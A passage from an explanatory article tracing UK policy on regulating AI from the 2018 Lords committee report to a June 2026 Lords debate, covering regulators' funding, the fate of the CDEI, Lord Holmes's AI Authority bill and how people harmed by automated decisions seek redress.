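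By 2019 the Government was planning a regulator for harmful online content. Doteveryone (2019) responded that the regulator must make a "tangible change" to people's experience of online services and do more than provide "technocratic fixes". It also said the regulator should ask the public about their concerns and tell them what it had done. This is a more demanding test than the AI committee had set for existing regulators, which was mainly that they should have adequate resources and powers.

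### UK policy since 2018

The Government agreed with the committee in its June 2018 response that blanket regulation of AI was inappropriate at that stage. The Lords debated the report that November on a motion to "take note" of it, which does not bind ministers. In December 2020 the House of Lords Liaison Committee, which oversees the work of other Lords committees, published a follow-up report called *No room for complacency*. Like the original committee, the Liaison Committee preferred sector regulators to general rules for AI, but it thought the regulators' staff needed training in the risks and opportunities of AI and asked the ICO to develop a course.

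A government white paper of March 2023 kept the same approach. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply, one of which was that people should be able to contest harmful decisions and obtain redress, but did not put them into law. In February 2024 the Government announced £10 million to help regulators develop their AI expertise. Divided among a dozen regulators, that is less than £1 million each. Three months later a House of Commons committee called the sum "clearly insufficient". The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, on which the Lords committee had placed much of its hope, never received the legal footing the Government had planned and became a unit within a government department.

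In July 2024 a new Government promised a law to regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models. This would be narrower than a general AI law and would not by itself help someone a bank or council had treated unfairly.

Lord Holmes, a member of the original committee, wanted to go further, and his 2023 private member's bill would have created an AI Authority to look for gaps in regulation and coordinate the existing regulators. The Authority resembles Doteveryone's Office for Responsible Technology, though this does not show that he took the idea from there. Discussing social media in *AI Regulation Report*, Holmes (2025) concluded that "outsourcing decisions to technology companies is not going to work".

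In the Lords on 4 June 2026, he called for a "cross-sector, principles-based, outcomes-focused" AI bill, according to Parallel Parliament. This may be consistent with the 2018 report, which rejected blanket regulation only "at this stage" and allowed for legislation later. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, with members from both Houses, has also been taking evidence on how the Government should regulate AI.

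At the time of the June 2026 debate, the UK had no general AI law and no dedicated AI regulator. Someone refused a loan by software could complain to the ICO about the use of their data and to the Financial Ombudsman Service about the lender, but might have to go to court over discrimination. Coldicutt had told the Communications Committee in 2018 that people did not know who to turn to when something went wrong online. People affected by decisions made with AI still have to work out which body deals with each part of their problem.
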